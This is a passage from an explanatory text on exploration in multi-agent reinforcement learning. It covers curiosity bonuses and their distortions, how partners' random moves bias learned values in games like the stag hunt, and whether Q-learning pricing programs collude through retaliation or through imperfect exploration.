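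This defence is less suited to partners. Pathak and colleagues want the features to include things that the agent cannot control but that affect it, such as a vehicle driven by another agent. But if that driver is erratic, the agent keeps getting a bonus from it. Leaving the driver out of the features removes the bonus for learning about something that matters to the agent. The large-scale study warns that features trained this way may miss important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

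### An agent that chooses whom to watch

Kim and colleagues tested which behaviours a curious agent pays attention to. Their learner sits in the middle of a simulated room and can only turn its head. Each quarter of the room contains one behaviour, performed by one or two plain spheres, and the learner can see at most one behaviour at a time. It trains a model to predict how the spheres will move, and its only reward is the curiosity bonus.

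Some spheres imitate inanimate objects: they stay still, move back and forth, or move at random. Others follow simple scripts for animate behaviour:

- reaching, in which a sphere visits the objects in its area one after another;
- chasing, in which one sphere pursues another;
- peekaboo, in which a sphere hides when the learner looks at it and peeks out if the learner keeps looking;
- mimicry, in which one sphere copies another's movements after a delay.

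Each animate script has a regular version and a more random one, which makes eight behaviours. The researchers tested each behaviour in two worlds. The first also contained a still, a periodic and a random sphere, and the second also contained three random spheres. They classed a learner as fixated on noise if, in the second world, its ratio of time watching the animate behaviour to time watching the random spheres was more than two standard deviations below that of a learner turning its head at random.

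Besides the three kinds of bonus described above, they tested model disagreement, which rewards differences between the predictions of several models, and an older form of learning progress, which compares the current model with the one just before it. The last column below gives the ratio of each learner's final prediction performance (the inverse of its error) to that of the learner that looked around at random.

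| Bonus | Behaviours with fixation on noise | Performance relative to random looking, among three random spheres |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 8 of 8 | 0.59 |
| Model disagreement | 7 of 8 | 0.76 |
| Random network distillation | 4 of 8 | 0.85 |
| Progress since the previous model | 0 of 8 | 2.46 |
| Progress since a slowly updated model | 0 of 8 | 13.79 |

Three of the bonuses did worse than looking at random. Unpredictable outcomes alone don't cause problems for random network distillation, but a randomly moving sphere reaches more places than the others, so it keeps producing unfamiliar observations. Comparing the current model with the previous one avoided fixation on the random sphere but gave a weak signal, because the two models were nearly the same. In the mixed world, that learner showed no clear preference for the animate sphere in seven of eight cases. The learner with the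 slowly updated model watched the animate spheres closely early on, then looked at them less once it could predict them.

The experiment measured skewed attention directly, but it did not test whether an agent trained on the skewed data acts worse. The learner had no task, and only the peekaboo sphere reacted to it. The reported error bars cover only the best five of ten runs, which makes the results look more consistent than they were.

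A learning-progress bonus can also cause a mismatch. Kim and colleagues left the random spheres out of their accuracy test because there was almost nothing to learn about them, but a deployed agent may still have to deal with erratic partners. A progress bonus can give it too few encounters with them, whereas a prediction-error bonus gives it too many.

### Distorted data and distorted objectives

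A bonus can do harm in two ways. It changes what the agent encounters, and it changes what the agent is trying to maximise.

The robot's corridors illustrate the harm to the data. Suppose $\beta$ is 30 and the robot goes south on nine trips out of ten. If it can tell the corridors apart, this does no lasting harm to a table of task values. But suppose the doorways look alike, and 90% of the people it meets in deployment behave like those in the north. People then yield 45% of the time in its training data, which makes going ahead worth −1, but 85% of the time in deployment, which makes it worth 7. The robot learns to wait even if it computes its values from the task reward alone, the same kind of error as in the trust example.

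The objective is distorted when the final policy learned from the combined reward. A robot trained that way still goes to the south corridor after deployment because its value estimates include the bonus, even if it no longer receives it. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour during training. Once their agent had collected all the task rewards it knew how to get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped in between laser gates. They suggest that such situations stayed rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach.

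A bonus that fades to zero would in principle leave only the task reward. But Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) showed in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* that its size and timing are hard to get right. One test used a hallway with a goal partway along it. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and 1 more for every ten steps it stayed there, while the unexplored cells beyond the goal drew it away. They varied the bonus weight from 0.01 to 100, and even small changes could decide whether an agent learned anything. Changing how fast the bonus faded had a similar effect.

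When both players in a game are driven by curiosity, they can learn to prolong it instead of trying to win. In the large-scale study, two such players played the table-tennis game Pong against each other, with no reward for points. Their rallies grew until they exceeded what the game's emulator could handle. The players had learned to return the ball, but long rallies are probably poor preparation for an opponent who is trying to end them.

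### Why designers keep the bonus

Removing the bonus eliminates both distortions, but it can leave gaps in coverage that reweighting cannot fill. In the large-scale study's maze without a television, agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while those with a bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

Schäfer and colleagues' other test, DeepSea, shows why. The agent moves down a grid one row at a time and must go right in every row to reach the goal. With 14 rows, random moves succeed about once in 16,000 episodes, and with 24 rows about once in 17 million. Each move to the right also carries a small penalty, so an agent that has not yet found the goal learns to go left. In the 14-row version, a standard agent without a bonus averaged a return of 0 over 100,000 training episodes. With a count-based bonus, it averaged 0.94 out of a possible 0.99.

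Partner behaviour can be equally hard to reach. A teammate may show how it handles an emergency only after a long joint task, and an opponent may use its best defence only against a strong attack. Having too many examples of such behaviour in the training data is often easier to correct than having none.

### Separate policies for exploring and for use

The main remedy uses the bonus to collect data but leaves it out of the final policy's objective. In Schäfer and colleagues' method, decoupled reinforcement learning (DeRL), an exploration policy $\pi_\beta$ acts in the environment and learns from the combined reward. A second, exploitation policy $\pi_e$ learns from the same experience but uses only the task reward. After training, the designer deploys $\pi_e$ and discards $\pi_\beta$.

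Because $\pi_e$ learns from another policy's actions, two of the three versions they tested use importance weights. The third uses Q-learning, which needs none.

DeRL tolerated a wider range of bonus weights and fading rates than single-policy agents did. In some of the harder tasks, it reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best of those agents. But the results varied a lot between tasks. The Q-learning version did well in DeepSea and averaged close to zero or below in every hallway task. In other tasks, returns dropped sharply during training.

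The researchers attribute this instability to the shift between the exploration and exploitation policies. When the two diverge, the importance weights become extreme, and some drops in return seemed to coincide with unstable weights. Limiting the size of the weights did not solve the problem. Training the exploration policy on the bonus alone made the policies diverge further. The exploitation policy still solved a ten-row DeepSea, although the exploration policy never earned high returns there. In the harder hallway task, the exploitation policy's performance seemed to suffer.

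What helped was a penalty for divergence between the policies, based on

$$D_{KL}(\pi_e \,\Vert\, \pi_\beta) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}.$$

This is zero if the policies are identical. If one goes ahead 90% of the time and the other 50%, it is about 0.37. In two tasks, with three runs each, the penalty kept the policies close and made returns less variable. It also limits how much the exploration policy can differ from the other, so setting it too high reduces the exploration that the bonus was meant to provide.

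DeRL corrects the objective but only part of the mismatch in the data. Its weights correct for how often the explorer took each action in a given state, but not for how often it met each kind of partner. The robot's exploitation policy would still learn that going ahead is worth −1 at the doorways that look alike, because nine tenths of its data come from the south corridor.

Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson (2019), in *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar separation to a team. Four hunters, each seeing only its immediate surroundings, have to surround prey on a grid. Prey in the valley is worth 5 and prey on the mountain 10, but half of the hunters' upward moves fail. Hunters that were all given a bonus learned faster but never found the best policy. The bonus seemed to keep distracting them when their behaviour should have settled.

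The researchers then gave the bonus only to a central agent, present only during training, that saw the whole grid and could control all four hunters. The hunters learned from the central agent's experience and their own, using only the task reward. Over eight runs, they learned even faster than with their own bonus and reached the best policy.

The central agent controls only half of the training episodes, chosen at random. If it controlled all of them, a hunter that made one decision differently after training could end up in situations that never came up in the data. The other half also lets each hunter learn how its teammates behave on their own, because in the central agent's episodes they follow a controller that will not exist in deployment.

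### Bonuses in recent multi-agent training

More recent work uses these bonuses to reduce the amount of experience that multi-agent training needs. In *Towards Better Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Exploration*, Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025) added random network distillation to TiZero, a self-play method for simulated eleven-a-side football whose original version took 40 days to train. After 170 million steps, agents with the bonus passed all ten preparatory scenarios, while agents without it passed 7.6 on average. The researchers reported an overall gain in sample efficiency of 18.8%.

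They also tested agents with and without the bonus against a scripted opponent that the agents had rarely met in training. Agents with the bonus took 0.11 shots per match, compared with 0.07 for those without it, and both versions scored about one goal in 50 matches. The researchers describe the agents with the bonus as slightly more offensive, but the differences are smaller than the variation between matches and runs, so there is little evidence that the bonus distorted the agents' objective.

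A different kind of extra reward changed the style of play much more. It came from a network that learned from the task reward to give more frequent feedback on individual actions. The resulting team kept the ball 60% longer than the original, made a fifth as many passes and never scored. It had got through the early scenarios quickly, possibly by settling on simple tactics that failed later.

A team also has to avoid exploring the same places twice. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) studied simulated rovers that earn a reward only if several of them observe the same point at once. Rovers with individual novelty bonuses tended to cluster in the same areas. Rewarding novelty for the whole team is difficult because every rover's behaviour changes as it learns, which makes estimates of what is new to the team unreliable.

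Their alternative gives each rover a bonus based on its own contribution. It compares how likely the rover's latest observation is, given what its teammates observe, with how likely its previous observation would have been given those same teammate observations. A fixed random network condenses the observations, so the method does not have to relearn how to represent the team as it changes. When there was only one distant point to find, teams with individual bonuses failed. Teams with the new bonus learned to observe it together, even when six rovers had to be there at once. The researchers expect the likelihood estimates to become less accurate in larger teams. They tested each rover only with teammates it had trained with, whose behaviour the same bonus had shaped.

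## Learning while the other agents are also exploring

During training, an agent makes some of its moves at random, and so do any other learners it trains with. Q-learning can leave the agent's own random moves out of its value estimates, but not a partner's.

### An agent's own random moves

In the cliff walk described earlier, Sarsa learns a longer path than Q-learning because its target is $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent takes next, including random moves. The agent picks one of four directions at random on 10% of its steps, so it accidentally steps off the edge on 2.5% of the steps it takes beside the cliff. A fall has a reward of −100, which lowers the average reward of each such step by about 2.5, or 25 over ten squares. Walking one row further from the edge adds only two steps. Sarsa's estimates include the accidental falls, so it learns to take the detour.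 Q-learning's target uses the highest-valued next action, which is never the step over the edge, so its estimates leave those falls out.

If learning and exploration both stop at this point, the Sarsa agent keeps taking the detour to avoid slips that no longer happen. It moves to the edge only if it continues learning while exploration decreases.

### A partner's random moves

In the stag hunt, a standard game about trust, two hunters each choose stag or hare without seeing the other's choice. If both choose stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who chooses stag alone gets 0.

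A learner that treats its partner as part of the environment estimates the value of an action $a$ as

$$Q(a) = \sum_b \mu(b)\, r(a,b),$$

where $\mu(b)$ is how often the partner takes action $b$ during training. Q-learning takes its maximum over the learner's own next actions, which leaves $\mu$ as it is. In a one-step game like this there is no next action, so Sarsa and Q-learning learn the same values.

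Suppose the partner prefers stag but explores at rate $\varepsilon$, picking one of the two actions at random when it does. It then chooses hare with probability $\varepsilon/2$, and stag is worth

$$4\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right) = 4 - 2\varepsilon.$$

| Partner's $\varepsilon$ | Partner chooses stag | Value of stag | Value of hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 3.8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 3.0 | 3 |
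| 0.8 | 60% | 2.4 | 3 |
| 0 (after training) | 100% | 4.0 | 3 |

Above $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the learner settles on hare, although the trained partner would always choose stag. It then loses 1 on every hunt. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, give the general threshold. With $r_c$ for joint stag, $r_h$ for hare and $r_s$ for stag alone, stag is the better choice if the partner chooses it more often than

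$$p^* = \frac{r_h - r_s}{r_c - r_s},$$

which is 3/4 here.

An exploration rate of 0.5 is high, but the tolerable rate falls quickly as the group grows. If a stag hunt needs $k$ partners and each explores at a rate of 0.1, they all choose stag with probability $0.95^k$. With five partners, stag is still worth 3.1 to the learner, but with six it is worth 2.9, so the learner stops preferring it. In a group of $n$ agents, the probability that at least one is exploring is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls global exploration. For 20 agents at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is 88%.

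Exploration also makes a partner's actions less informative. Suppose a teammate in a card game holds one of two equally likely hands and has five possible moves, and its preferred move is different for each hand. According to *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the probability of a move $u$ given the hand is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[u \text{ is the preferred move}] + \frac{\varepsilon}{5}.$$

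If the teammate plays the move that fits the first hand, that hand is 98% likely at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but only 86% likely at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Once the teammate stops exploring, the move identifies the hand with certainty, so an agent trained among heavy explorers will give the move too little weight.

### Exploratory action noise

HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014) named the general problem "exploratory action noise" in *CLEANing the Reward*. An agent cannot tell which part of its reward reflects how the environment works and which part comes from other agents' random moves. Both teammates and competitors face this problem, including rival pricing algorithms that try out prices on each other.

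In the stag hunt the noise puts the learner off a good action. It can also make agents depend on each other's random moves. HolmesParker and colleagues tested this in the Gaussian Squeeze, a game in which each agent picks a number and the team's score depends on the sum $x$:

$$G(x) = x\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The score rises with $x$ until $x$ is somewhat above $\mu$, then falls. When the agents stopped exploring after 1,000 episodes, their score dropped, whether they had used on-policy or off-policy updates.

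Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues (2015), in *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning*, trained agents on the same game at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, froze their policies and then replaced some of the agents with ones that acted at random. The team of agents did best when about 10% of its members acted at random.

The settings of one of their later experiments show how this can happen. 1,000 agents each picked a number from 0 to 9, with $\mu = 200$ and $\sigma = 400$, which makes 400 the best total. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 100 agents are exploring at any time. They pick 4.5 on average, so they contribute about 450, which is already above 400. The best response for everyone else is to pick 0. If all the agents learn that and then stop exploring, the total and the score are both 0.

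### CLEAN rewards

HolmesParker and colleagues' remedy takes the exploration out of the agents' behaviour. In training, every agent takes the action it currently thinks best. Each then works out privately what the team would have scored had it alone done something else. Its reward for considering the alternative $a_i'$ is

$$C_i(a) = G(a_{a_i \leftarrow a_i'}) - G(a),$$

where $a$ is the list of actions the agents took and the first term replaces agent $i$'s action with $a_i'$. The researchers call these CLEAN rewards, for Coordinated Learning without Exploratory Action Noise.

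In a team version of the stag hunt, the score is the sum of both hunters' rewards. The team scores 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare, and 3 if they choose differently. If both hunters currently prefer stag, switching to hare would change the team score by $3 - 8 = -5$, so each stays with stag. The partner's exploration rate no longer matters because the partner never acts at random. But if both currently prefer hare, switching to stag would change the score by $3 - 6 = -3$, so each stays with hare. The method removes the noise from the partner's exploration but doesn't find improvements that require both agents to change together.

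In the Gaussian Squeeze with 1,000 agents and $\mu = \sigma = 175$, agents with CLEAN rewards came close to the best possible score and did five times as well as those using the next best method, difference rewards. Difference rewards also compare the team's score with a hypothetical one in which the agent did something else, but the agents carry out their exploratory actions in the shared environment. HolmesParker and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to exploratory action noise.

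A gap that large is unusual. In Colby and colleagues' version with ten actions, difference rewards reached about 96% of the CLEAN score. CLEAN scored clearly higher with fifteen actions, where random choices disturb the total more.

To compute a CLEAN reward, an agent must know the formula for $G$ and the whole team's states and actions. Colby and colleagues say that agents never have this information in practice, so they approximate the reward. The system broadcasts only the team's score after each round, and each agent learns to predict that score from its own action. The difference between two predictions replaces the exact reward. With 1,000 agents, the approximation reached 94% of the exact method's performance with fifteen actions but only 75% with ten. In a second task, choosing which of 1,000 faulty sensors to combine, it reached 98%.

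Because the agents always take their preferred action, the prediction for each action gets new data only while that action is preferred. The prediction for an action that has never been preferred stays at its starting value, so the approximation loses some of the coverage that open exploration provides.

Both versions assume that the other agents don't change. Colby and colleagues describe a team of 100 agents in which 20 each find a change that would help on its own. If all 20 make their changes at once, the score may fall. The approximate version sometimes beat the exact one, which Colby and colleagues attribute to fewer agents changing their policies at the same time.

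CLEAN rewards also require control over every partner during training, so they can't be used with human users or most rivals. They are the right correction only if partners stop making random moves in deployment. If a human partner spoils 30% of stag hunts by mistake, stag is worth 2.8 and hare really is better.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports that, in a repeated stag hunt where hunting hare gives a reward of 2, agents that had learned to hunt stag, and so relied on a steady partner, lost much of their return when the researchers disturbed their partner's behaviour. Hare hunters were barely affected. But before the disturbance, stag teams had returns near 60 and hare teams near 20, so a stag hunter could lose a lot and still be ahead.

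### Discounting a partner's failures

Some methods change how the learner reacts to bad results instead of changing how the partner explores. Hysteretic learning uses a smaller step size when a result is worse than expected. If the step size is 0.1 for better-than-expected results and 0.01 for worse ones, and the partner explores at a rate of 0.8, the estimated value of stag settles around 3.75 instead of 2.4, and the learner keeps hunting stag. That is the right choice if the partner fails to hunt stag only because it is exploring. But the learner would also hunt stag with a partner that permanently chose it only a quarter of the time, even though stag would then be worth only 1 on average. Ganguly and colleagues note that such optimistic methods are good at discovering cooperation but lose it when a partner stays noisy.

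Caution makes the original problem worse. Ganguly and colleagues show that a learner that subtracts a penalty for variability needs a more reliable partner before it will hunt stag. With a penalty of half a standard deviation, for example, the partner must choose stag 90% of the time instead of 75%, so the highest exploration rate the learner can tolerate in its partner falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Their own method makes every update smaller when the partner is hard to predict. It multiplies the update by

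$$\frac{1}{1+\beta\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)},$$

where $\hat p$ is a running estimate of how often the partner cooperates and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. They report that it kept cooperation near 100% under partner noise that made ordinary learners give up, although it failed when partners changed extremely fast.

### Annealing exploration

Designers normally anneal exploration, meaning they lower it gradually, so the partner's random moves should largely disappear before training ends. HolmesParker and colleagues say this does not fully solve the problem, because the agents still take real exploratory actions before then. Whether annealing works depends on what the learner still tries and how much weight it gives to old results.

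In the example of the partner who prefers stag, the learner's estimate for stag may have fallen to 2.4 by the time the partner stops exploring. From then on, every attempt at stag yields a reward of 4. With a step size of 0.1, five attempts raise the estimate above 3 and the learner switches to stag. If the learner picks at random on 1% of rounds, it attempts stag about once in 200 rounds, so the correction takes about 1,000 rounds. If it instead averages all its results equally and has already tried stag 1,000 times, it needs more than 600 attempts, or about 120,000 rounds. A replay buffer that still holds the partner's old behaviour adds to the delay.

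If the learner has also stopped exploring, it no longer tries stag, so it never corrects its estimate of 2.4 for stag. Annealing therefore works when the partner explores less while the learner is still exploring, but it fails if both stop together too soon.

Slow annealing can also fail when both hunters are learning. At the start both act at random, so stag is worth 2 and hare is worth 3, and both come to prefer hare. Each then chooses stag only when exploring, with probability $\varepsilon/2$, so stag is worth $2\varepsilon$, and lowering $\varepsilon$ reduces its value further. By the end of training, hare is the correct response to the partner's final policy, but early exploration has changed what the partner will do in deployment.

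Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, mathematically analysed learning among exploring agents that use a smooth form of Q-learning. The agents choose actions with higher estimated value more often, and a temperature parameter sets how random their choices are. In their stag hunt, each agent gets 3 if both hunt stag and 1.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets 0. Against a partner acting at random, hunting hare therefore earns 1.75 on average and hunting stag earns 1.5. When the researchers started the agents near joint stag, raised exploration and then lowered it to zero, the agents ended at joint hare and stayed there. Enough exploration by just one agent leads to the same result from any starting point.

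The same process can help when the actions that lead to the more rewarding outcome also have the higher expected reward against a partner acting at random. A burst of exploration then moves agents to that outcome from a worse one. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that both the gain and the loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game.

An experiment with neural networks also found lasting effects of exploration during training. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026), 900 agents on a grid shared one deep Q-network, and each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In this game, defecting always scores higher in a single round, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. The agents' temperature fell throughout 95,000 training steps, then was fixed at 0.10 for 5,000 test steps with learning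 off. Over 30 runs per setting, agents that had explored more in training cooperated less in the test, although all groups then explored under the same rule.

Old records in the replay buffer are an unlikely cause, because the buffer held only 90,000 records, which 900 agents fill in 100 steps. Weng and Lee blame the shared network, which has to fit every agent's experience without information about how much the others are exploring. When they added the temperature and the stage of training to each agent's input, cooperation no longer fell as exploration rose. Splitting the agents into ten groups with separate networks also stopped the steady decline, but cooperation was much lower overall. The temperature kept falling until training ended, so the agents had no long period at a steady temperature in which to relearn, and such a period might have helped.

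Continued exploration can also help agents abandon a bad habit. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied agents that earn extra reward for keeping their choices varied. If $z$ is the logarithm of how much likelier an agent is to take one action than another, it changes as

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D - \eta z,$$

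where $D$ is the current difference in value between the actions and $\eta$ is the strength of exploration. The second term makes the agent forget. At $\eta = 0.1$, an old preference loses half its weight in about seven units of time, and at $\eta = 0$ it never fades.

In their prisoner's dilemma, defection also damages a shared environment. A moderate $\eta$ weakened strong preferences for defection, which helped preserve the environment and made cooperation more valuable to agents that cared enough about the future. Cooperation could then become the outcome agents reached from any starting point. But these agents explore at a constant rate, so the result does not show that they would keep cooperating if exploration were turned off for deployment.

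## Pricing algorithms: how exploration shapes what each learns about its rival

Economists have studied joint exploration in simulated markets where two learning programs set competing prices. Each program's profit depends on its rival's price, so each has to learn how the rival responds, and it does much of this learning while both are still trying prices at random. In many of these experiments, the programs end up charging well above the competitive price. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because each program has learned that its rival would retaliate against a price cut or because each has failed to discover that a price cut would be profitable.

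### Two programs and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment, period after period. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first sells

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

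and earns $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$. In a single period, the competitive outcome is for both to charge about 1.47. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

A Q-learning program sets each firm's price. It chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and it remembers what both firms charged in the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations and, with 15 prices to choose from in each, 3,375 table entries. The exploration rate fades with time $t$:

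$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

In the main experiment, $\beta$ was $4 \times 10^{-6}$, so the programs explored on every move at first, on 67% of moves after 100,000 periods, and on 2% after a million. Random exploration alone updated each entry about 20 times on average. Training ended when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

The researchers measured the result by the profit gain,

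$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm after training, $\pi_N$ the competitive profit and $\pi_M$ the monopoly profit. Over 1,000 runs it averaged 85%. With three firms it was 64%, and with four 56%.

Most economists do not count high prices as collusion unless a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. To look for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period, then let both programs follow their learned policies. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both programs then raised their prices back to the old level, mostly within five to seven periods.

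Suppose both firms charge 1.78, a common outcome, and each earns 0.32 per period. A firm that cuts its price to about 1.6 earns 0.355 in that period. The rival then cuts its price to about 1.54, the first firm charges close to that too, and each earns about 0.25. That period's loss is already twice the gain from the first cut. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the total discounted profit of the program that made it.

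Other results also pointed to punishment. Programs priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory, and so could not punish, or when they maximized only current profit, and so could not be deterred by future punishment. After a small forced price cut, both firms went on to charge less than the cut price, which Calvano and colleagues thought hard to explain if the programs were just drifting back to their earlier prices.

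### Spontaneous coupling

Learners without memory can nevertheless keep prices high in some settings. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, showed how this happens in a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. At $g = 1.8$ a player ends up with:

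| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Defect | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Defecting yields a payoff 0.2 higher than cooperating, whatever the partner does. In a market, cooperating corresponds to charging a high price and defecting to charging a low one.

Both players use Q-learning without memory, with a constant step size and a constant exploration rate of 0.1, so each takes its preferred action on 95% of rounds. Leaving future rewards aside, their play goes through a cycle:

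1. Both prefer to cooperate. Each nearly always cooperates with a cooperating partner, so its estimate for cooperating settles near 3.5. Its rare defections earn about 3.7 on average.
2. The estimate for defecting slowly overtakes the estimate for cooperating, and one player switches to defection.
3. The other player now gets 1.8 for cooperating. Its estimate drops, and it soon switches too.
4. Both players now get 2 for defecting. They defect on 95% of rounds, so their estimates for defecting fall quickly. They rarely cooperate, so their estimates for cooperating stay close to what they were while the partner cooperated.
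5. The estimate for defecting falls below the estimate for cooperating. Both players return to cooperation at nearly the same time.

Each player compares what it earned when both cooperated with what it earned when both defected. Each number is roughly right for the rounds that produced it, but the comparison is misleading because the partner behaved differently in the two sets of rounds. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the players' estimates spontaneous coupling. It needs no communication, and neither player observes the other's actions.

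They analysed a continuous-time approximation of the game in which both players start with the same estimates. Cooperation can persist there only if the exploration rate is below

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}},$$

which is 0.67 at $g = 1.8$ and 0.18 at $g = 1.2$. Below this threshold, the starting estimates determine whether the players end up in the cycle or in lasting defection. At $g = 1.8$ and an exploration rate of 0.1, players in the cycle prefer cooperation about 99% of the time.

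The cycle depends on the two estimates changing at different speeds. Suppose that after every round the program also calculated what the other action would have earned against the same move by the partner, and updated both estimates with the same step size. Against a cooperator it would record 3.8 for defecting and 3.6 for cooperating, and against a defector it would record 2.0 for defecting and 1.8 for cooperating. The estimates would then rise and fall together. Once the starting values had faded, the estimate for defecting would stay 0.2 higher, and the players would settle on defection.

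Banchio and Mantegazza proved a general version of this result. If one action is best whatever the other players do, a learner that updates all its estimates at the same speed learns to prefer that action, even if the other players use different algorithms. More random exploration also helps, because it brings the update speeds closer together. However, a seller can work out the reward of a price it didn't charge only if it knows how much it would have sold at that price.

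### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call collusion genuine if the programs keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation, and spurious if they are just missing a chance to earn more. They argue that the method of exploration strongly affects which occurs.

They tested this in a market where each unit costs 1, buyers pay at most 2 and everyone buys from the cheaper seller. The programs had no memory, so any high prices would have to be spurious. With random exploration that faded over time, prices almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With optimistic initialisation they ended substantially higher.

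Optimistic initialisation starts every estimate above the action's true value. When the agent tries an action and gets less than it expected, it lowers that estimate and moves on to an action that still looks better. It explores this way without random moves, but the exploration eventually stops. Suppose a program charges 1.6 while its rival charges 1.5. It sells nothing and lowers its estimate for 1.6. If both programs later settle at 1.8, each earns 0.4 per period, and a price of 1.6 would now earn 0.6. The program may never discover this, because its estimate for 1.6 dates from when the rival charged less. Sutton and Barto warn against optimistic initialisation in changing environments, and a rival that is still learning changes the environment.

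Banchio and Mantegazza also started their simulated players with optimistic estimates. According to Calvano and colleagues, such players learn to defect if they start with neutral estimates or explore more.

The same contrast appeared in programs that remembered the last period's prices. When the programs gave so little weight to future profit that the threat of retaliation could not influence them, random explorers priced near cost, while optimistic ones still priced high. When random explorers gave enough weight to future profit, they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and punished forced price cuts. Calvano and colleagues classify this as genuine collusion.

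Lambin (2024) argues in *Less than meets the eye* that the high prices of random explorers are spurious as well. Early in training, each program estimates what its prices earn while its rival is also experimenting. These estimates can be far from what the prices would earn once both programs charge their preferred prices, but they are slow to change. If both programs reduce their exploration together, they may never discover that a price cut would be profitable. The stag hunter in the previous section had the same problem when both hunters stopped exploring too soon. In Lambin's account, joint experimentation and slow relearning produce both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and the punishments do not keep prices high.

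Lambin also repeated the 2020 experiment with programs that had no memory and reports that prices still ended above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues had found only modest profit gains in that case, little more than the coarse set of prices would produce by itself. Their argument for genuine collusion relies on memoryless programs pricing competitively, so the disagreement matters. The price of 1.07 does not settle the disagreement, because it comes from a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, which makes undercutting far more profitable.

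Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly concluded that programs buying and selling electricity stored in batteries could reach seemingly collusive outcomes through imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategies, and that a regulator could prevent these outcomes by requiring decentralised learning or by intervening while the programs learned. If poor exploration is the cause, a better learner should be able to exploit these programs. *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, reports simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms did so.

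### Frozen programs and unfamiliar rivals

Another way to test what a program has learned is to stop its learning and change its rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 2020 market for two million periods each, then froze the policies and switched off exploration. Their collusion index works like the profit gain but uses prices, so it is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The trained pairs averaged 0.669, or a price of about 1.78.

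They then paired frozen programs from different runs, so that each faced a partner it had never trained with. Across 2,000 random pairings, the index fell 80% to 0.134, and the average price fell to about 1.53. The index still fell to 0.138 when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Having settled on the same price in training was therefore not enough for two programs to maintain it together.

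In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had also given trained programs new rivals, with exploration off but learning still on. The profit gain first fell from 85% to about 20%. This agrees well with the later result, since the profit gain is about 22% if both firms charge 1.53. As the programs adapted to each other, the profit gain regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The programs could thus learn to coordinate with a new rival, but their training with the old one gave them little coordination at first.

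Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also repeated the forced price cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and the one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. On average, the cut gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 afterwards. So far, this matches the evidence for punishment.

But a firm can do more than cut its price once and return to its old policy. Because the rival's policy was frozen, the researchers knew how it would respond to every combination of prices and could calculate the best possible policy against it. Adopting that policy raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by as much as 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response, and only one pair consisted of two such programs.

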